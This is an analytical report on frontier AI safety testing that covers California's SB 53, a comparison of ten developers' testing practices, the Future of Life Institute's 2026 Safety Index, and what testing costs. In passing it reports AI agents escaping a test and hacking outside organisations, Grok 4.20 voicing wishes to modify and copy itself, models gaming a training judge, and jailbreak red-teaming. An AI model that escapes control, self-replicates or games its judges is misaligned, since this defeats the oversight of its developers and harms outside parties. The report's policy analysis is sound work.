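California does not appear to have imposed any penalties under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The state's Attorney General has shown that he will act against an AI company, but his January order to xAI relied on other laws. In February he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

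The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a model's escape from control generally counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, California decided the incident fell below the threshold. The law's author, Scott Wiener, says the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. Muse Spark 1.1's break-in at an outside organisation was probably below the threshold too, unless it did far more damage than anyone has reported.

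### What the laws leave out

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of testers or require any particular test. A developer could comply with a safety team as small as the one xAI reportedly had in 2025, if it committed in its framework only to what that team could do. It could also choose easy public question sets and never test a helpful-only model. The state can't use SB 53 to stop a release, however bad the test results are.

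Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. This criticism is a little harsh, since developers must also publish results and can be fined for breaking their promises. But California has no routine way to check the accuracy of published results, and the Illinois audits won't start for more than a year.

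The reach of California's law over foreign developers of open-weight models is uncertain. Its duties aren't limited to companies based in California, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* suggests that it may apply outside the state, whereas New York's law covers only activity within New York. Publishing weights should count as deployment, because the definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification.

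Even so, the thresholds exclude some of these companies. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far too low for it to count as a large developer this year. It would have to disclose only the basic facts about a frontier model, and the penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller developers. Mistral Large 4 probably took 15% to 20% of the computing needed to count as a frontier model. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so whether it counts as a large developer depends on how much computing it used to train Qwen.

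California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from those behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. Lower thresholds would cover more Chinese developers, but California would still have to collect any fines from companies in China. An American cloud company that only hosts Chinese models wouldn't have to publish anything on the developers' behalf, because SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model.

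## How the developers compare in staff, tests and authority

American state laws and the European Code let developers write most of their own testing rules, so companies under the same law can do very different amounts of testing. The table compares the seven developers with the three leading labs. The count of risk areas comes from evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, while the other columns include some later releases. "Unknown" means no reliable public information exists.

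| Developer | Testing staff | Risk areas documented, out of five | Elicitation | External evaluators | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown | 5 | Tools, longer reasoning, repeated attempts, helpful-only versions | UK AISI, later METR | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Unknown (about 200 in all safety work) | 4 | Tools, repeated attempts, versions that refuse less | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular, Apollo Research | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |
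| Google DeepMind | Unknown | 5 | Tools, longer reasoning, multi-turn prompts | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | A launch forum, independence unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | 4 | Tools, repeated attempts, helpful-only versions | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Chief AI officer |
| xAI | Two or three for most of 2025, unknown since | 4 | Safeguards removed, few other details | Some, unnamed | Unknown |
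| Z.ai | Unknown (10+ in product safety) | 0 | Mostly unknown | None for GLM-5, security partners for GLM-5.3 | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Unknown before release | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | UK AISI and CAISI, before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Unnamed companies and state authorities for Large 4 | Unknown |

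The staff column is the least useful because almost no developer discloses how many testers it has. The only real figure, for xAI, comes from two insiders, and the team may have grown since. Without more figures, it is impossible to say how many more testers OpenAI has than Mistral.

The external evaluators listed had different levels of access. In the Institute's survey, Google DeepMind named three evaluators of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had left out of the model card. It switched off its filters for them, while OpenAI and Meta also gave some evaluators helpful-only versions. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest period of continuous access was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and OpenAI offers to, and both say that payment doesn't depend on the findings. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a launch. OpenAI has a stronger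 record overall than Meta, but Meta did better on the timing of outside tests. Meta's testers finished before its employees used Muse Spark widely, whereas OpenAI's finished after its staff had started using GPT-5.5.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are the clearest about who decides on a launch. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases under the safety framework, and the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Institute found it unclear whether either can veto the decision. OpenAI has the strongest formal check on its executives, since a board committee can reverse their decisions. At Meta, the chief AI officer must approve each release, and the framework doesn't specify what power the board has over that decision.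 xAI requires someone to find a model's risks acceptable before release, but it is unknown who makes that judgment.

A company can also have this authority without documenting it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so someone there can delay a release. In the survey, Z.ai reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and the ability to restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. Those arrangements help only with its hosted service.

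### Two developers with four risk areas each

The Institute's evidence sheet covers one flagship model per company and five risk areas: biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, scheming, and manipulation. Scheming here includes deception and other signs that a model is pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented work in all five areas. OpenAI and Meta documented work in every area except manipulation, and xAI did so in every area except AI research. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral documented no work in any of them.

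On this count OpenAI and xAI are equal, with four each. Their cyber tests show how little that means:

| Type of test | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | None reported | WMDP |
| Hacking puzzles | Professional-level challenges | Cybench |
| Real flaws in web applications | CVE-Bench | None reported |
| Simulated networks | 15 networks | None reported |
| Open-ended search for unknown flaws | Days of work on browsers and other software | None reported |
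| Outside organisations | Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | None reported |

xAI and OpenAI each get one point for cyber. xAI could earn its point by running two public test sets, which takes a few days at most. OpenAI had to build and maintain simulated networks, give its model days to look for new flaws, and prepare special versions for three outside organisations.

The additional tests also measure different abilities. A model can do well on multiple-choice questions about hacking without being able to break into anything, and a puzzle with a hidden answer is much simpler than a company network. If Grok 4.1 did badly on Cybench because xAI gave it poor tools, neither of xAI's tests would have revealed the problem. OpenAI had a better chance of noticing such errors. GPT-5.5 looked more capable on OpenAI's own simulated networks than on UK AISI's, which gave readers a reason to be cautious about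 both results.

The number of areas credited to each developer also depends on how the Institute classified the tests. For xAI, the entry on manipulation refers back to the entry on scheming, which lists MASK and a test of whether the model gives in to users. The same two tests therefore count towards two of xAI's four areas, although its model card also included a persuasion game. Meta had a model try to talk simulated victims into scams, but the Institute classified this under cyber. If the Institute had counted it as manipulation, Meta would have had five areas, one more than OpenAI. Yet two of the Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI had the broadest coverage.

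A zero can be just as misleading, because the count measures documentation. Z.ai reported a score for GLM-5 on CyberGym, which is closer to real hacking than either of xAI's two tests. The Institute didn't count the score because Z.ai presented it as a measure of performance and drew no conclusion about risk. In the survey, Z.ai also reported training a model further on potentially dangerous tasks to test for deception or autonomy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they hadn't done this for their flagship models. Z.ai gave no results, so its answer hardly changes the comparison.

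A better way to compare the companies in each area would be to check whether the model had to carry out a realistic task, whether outsiders ran their own tests, and whether the developer had published the level at which it would act. For cyber, OpenAI met all three criteria with GPT-5.5, while xAI, on the evidence in the sheet, met none with Grok 4.1.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

For its Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched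 their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

The Institute's results use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
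| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing and a more detailed account of how its models could cause harm. They marked it down partly for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It failed on current harms after the scandal over sexualised images, and the Institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team".

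The overall ranking is a poor guide to testing, because risk assessment makes up only a sixth of the score. The rest covers matters such as military work, whistleblowing, lobbying and deaths that families blame on chatbots, none of which shows whether a company can measure a model's ability to help make a weapon. On risk assessment alone, xAI came fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, which both beat it overall. That ranking reflects xAI's testing more fairly, since it published dangerous-capability results and the other two published almost none.

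Companies also score better on the Index if they disclose more. Answering the Institute's survey is itself one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit and also leaves the reviewers with less evidence. The four that didn't answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the bottom four places. They may also have done the least testing, but the Index doesn't separate the effect of less testing from that of less disclosure. It is reasonable to penalise silence, because a test that nobody hears about can't reassure the public, but doing so makes the grade a weaker measure of what happens inside the company.

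One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. This indicator has little to do with practice, because a company could reject that position and still test its models thoroughly.

Some of the evidence on xAI was out of date. The Institute assessed Grok 4.1, although xAI had published the model card for Grok 4.20 on 7 April, eight weeks before the deadline. That card must have been early enough to include, since the Institute assessed DeepSeek on V4, which came out on 24 April. The Institute also used xAI's safety framework from August 2025, although xAI had replaced it in December.

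This could have changed xAI's overall grade, which was 0.05 points short of a D-. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a D instead of a D- for risk assessment would have added 0.3 points in that domain and 0.05 overall, almost exactly the amount xAI lacked. The reviewers might have been more generous if they had seen the alignment audit of Grok 4.20 and its use of outside testers, neither of which appears in the entry for Grok 4.1.

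But the newer card could also have lowered the grade. It still included no tests of AI research, an omission one reviewer had listed among the "gaping holes" in xAI's work, and it reported much worse results for agents. Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* says the company ran its own safety evaluations before offering the model to cloud customers and found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated and offered there. xAI probably deserved a low grade on either card, but the difference between an F and a D- shouldn't carry much weight.

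The Index also contains mistakes. The Institute praises Meta for bug bounties (rewards to outsiders who find problems) that cover catastrophic risks, but according to its own evidence sheet, the programme for Meta AI is limited to privacy and security flaws. The Index's broad tiers are more reliable than its exact rankings. Reviewers would have to be badly wrong in several domains for Mistral to overtake Anthropic, while Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 points apart.

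### Can automated tests do the work of a large team?

xAI's audit of Grok 4.20 is a good example of how far a few people can get with software. The audit covered three models, and among other things xAI learned that the rate at which its models endorsed users' delusions had fallen from 8% in Grok 4.1 to 2% in Grok 4.20. A person would have needed weeks to conduct and mark all the conversations by hand. The company can also repeat the audit on its next model at little extra cost.

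Developers save the most labour when the test already exists and the answers are easy to mark. Creating tests takes much of the work, and xAI could run biology question sets with two or three people because others had already built the sets.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the Cybench problems that Anthropic used, on single attempts, and the company reported that its latest models were close to the maximum score on hacking puzzles of this type. Once every strong model scores this high, running the test again provides little information, even if it is cheap. A harder test is then needed, and for cyber or biology, designing one takes someone who knows the field.

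Researchers also have to interpret the results. In its audit, xAI asked Grok 4.20 what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. The model expressed desires to modify itself, become more intelligent, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. It could have been imitating science fiction, or the answer could be an early sign of something important. xAI does not interpret the answer. More automated runs would show how often the model gives such answers, but researchers would have to design new experiments to find out whether the answers predict its behavior.

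During training, xAI has a language model judge how bad Grok's behaviour is and penalises Grok accordingly. Grok may learn to avoid only what the judge objects to, and if a similar model also marks the safety tests, that model may miss the same bad behaviour the judge missed. People would have to read a sample of the transcripts to catch this. Automation can also repeat a human mistake thousands of times, as when a wrong setting limited xAI's multilingual refusal test to English.

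Anthropic's biologists and chemists found that Opus 4.7 was good at combining published research but weak at new approaches. It also gave too little detail on laboratory procedures and was overconfident that steps would work. These faults might make a plan fail in practice, and a multiple-choice test could easily miss them. A developer also needs people with the right expertise to set a useful human baseline. xAI concedes that the expert scores it borrowed from earlier research probably underestimate people with experience of the particular problem.

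For its decision on AI research, Anthropic relied partly on a senior employee who talked to staff and observed their work to judge whether the model could replace its researchers. It didn't use scores from automated research tasks to decide. This makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check, but it also suggests that even a developer with many automated tests doesn't trust them to settle its hardest questions.

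Safeguards can be attacked with large amounts of computing or by a few skilled people. OpenAI used a great deal of computing instead of people to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, while UK AISI's experts had found one in GPT-5.5 in only six hours. The models and safeguards were different, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable, but the AISI result is a good reason for a small developer to pay a few skilled attackers before it builds an automated system.

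Developers can buy some of this expertise from outside organisations. LatchBio, for example, ran several of the biology evaluations of Grok 4.6 that xAI has published. On a separate biosecurity benchmark, the model refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI points out that no other model in its comparison scored above 50% on both. But Grok didn't refuse about 41% of the red-team tasks, and a biologist would need to examine those cases to judge whether the help was dangerous.

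With automation, a team of three could run an alignment audit as well as public question sets on every major release, but it would still need outside help with work that depends on experts. Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a safety team is small, but it also leaves developers less excuse for publishing no results.

### Does money explain the gap?

A basic testing programme costs little compared with training a powerful model. Based on Hugging Face's figures, running one model through nine agent benchmarks eight times would cost about $36,000. Those benchmarks measure general ability, but tests of dangerous capabilities that use similar amounts of computing should cost about the same. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions. Together, the benchmark runs and the prize would cost about $61,000,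 or about 0.06% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

Bug bounties are a cheap way for a small team to get expert help, because the company pays mainly for results. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. According to the Institute, xAI also has a bounty programme, which pays up to $20,000 but explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety problems. Money probably doesn't explain the exclusion, since xAI already has a system for receiving and paying for reports. However, xAI might need more staff to read reports on these topics, because many would be trivial or wrong. The Institute found no public bounty programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

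Richer companies also didn't consistently get better results. Alibaba's revenue is hundreds of times Z.ai's, but both failed on risk assessment. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world when it published its brief model card for Llama 4.

Like Alibaba, Amazon combines online shopping with a large cloud business. The Institute didn't grade Amazon, but in 2025 the company published an evaluation of Nova Premier, a model that wasn't among the strongest available, against its own safety framework. The evaluation covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and automated AI research. Amazon used automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helped people, and concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. Alibaba could afford the same work for Qwen but has published nothing comparable.

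Amazon's example shows that a developer doesn't need to lead the field to have a reason to test. It doesn't show that a small company could do as much, and Amazon's conclusion is still its judgement of its own product. Amazon had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and Alibaba hadn't, which may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise.

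Money matters more for the most expensive tests. A laboratory trial would be a heavy cost for Z.ai but a minor one for Meta or Alibaba. Large companies can also pay many contractors at once, as Meta did for Muse Spark, to get more done in the few weeks before a launch. A lack of money is a good explanation for why Z.ai hasn't run a human trial, but not for why it has no published framework or why DeepSeek has reported no biology scores.

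### Do developers behind the frontier need less testing?

There is a serious argument that less capable models need less testing. If criminals can already use a more capable model, a weaker one adds little to what they can do. Experts in biosecurity and hacking are scarce, so they should spend their time on the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. Requiring every developer to run the same tests would also favour the largest companies. The European Code reflects part of this reasoning by exempting comparably safe models from external evaluation.

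xAI used a version of the argument for Grok 4.20's cyber risk, and Anthropic reasoned similarly when it judged Opus 4.7 by the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic was in a better position to do so because it had tested both models itself and knew how they differed. xAI was comparing its model with other companies' products, whose safeguards it didn't control.

A comparison between models has to include their safeguards. A criminal may get little help from the most capable model if its developer filters requests, monitors accounts and registers users. A weaker model that answers freely could then be the most useful one available. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, so xAI needed to consider more than the model's position behind the frontier on Cybench.

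The argument is even weaker for open-weight models. In the Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had further trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on biology and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. OpenAI considered this test unnecessary for GPT-5.5. By the same logic, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Mistral need the test more than Anthropic does, but none of them has published one for biology or cyber.

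The lag behind the leaders is also short. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's result on UK AISI's simulated company network three months later, just before Kimi K3's weights were due for release. Recruiting experts and developing good tests takes longer than that, so developers that wait until they catch up to build a testing team will probably be too late.

A developer also needs tests to know that it is behind. The gap can differ by subject, as it did for DeepSeek V4, and it can close suddenly, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3's hacking ability. A company that had assumed it was safely behind, and so hadn't tested, would have learned only after release that the gap had closed.

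The leading developers have also begun to use competitors as an excuse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's framework now lets the company consider how much risk it adds to what competitors already pose, though its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any release that relies heavily on that argument. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. If weaker developers rely on the leaders' testing while the leaders relax their standards because of competitors, the total risk may keep rising even though each decision looks reasonable by itself.

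The argument still justifies a small developer skipping its own laboratory trial if its model is closed, well protected and clearly weaker than another model it can be directly compared with. The developer should still run the inexpensive tests that would show whether its model has caught up. An open-weight developer needs to do more, including testing what its model can do after someone has trained away its refusals.
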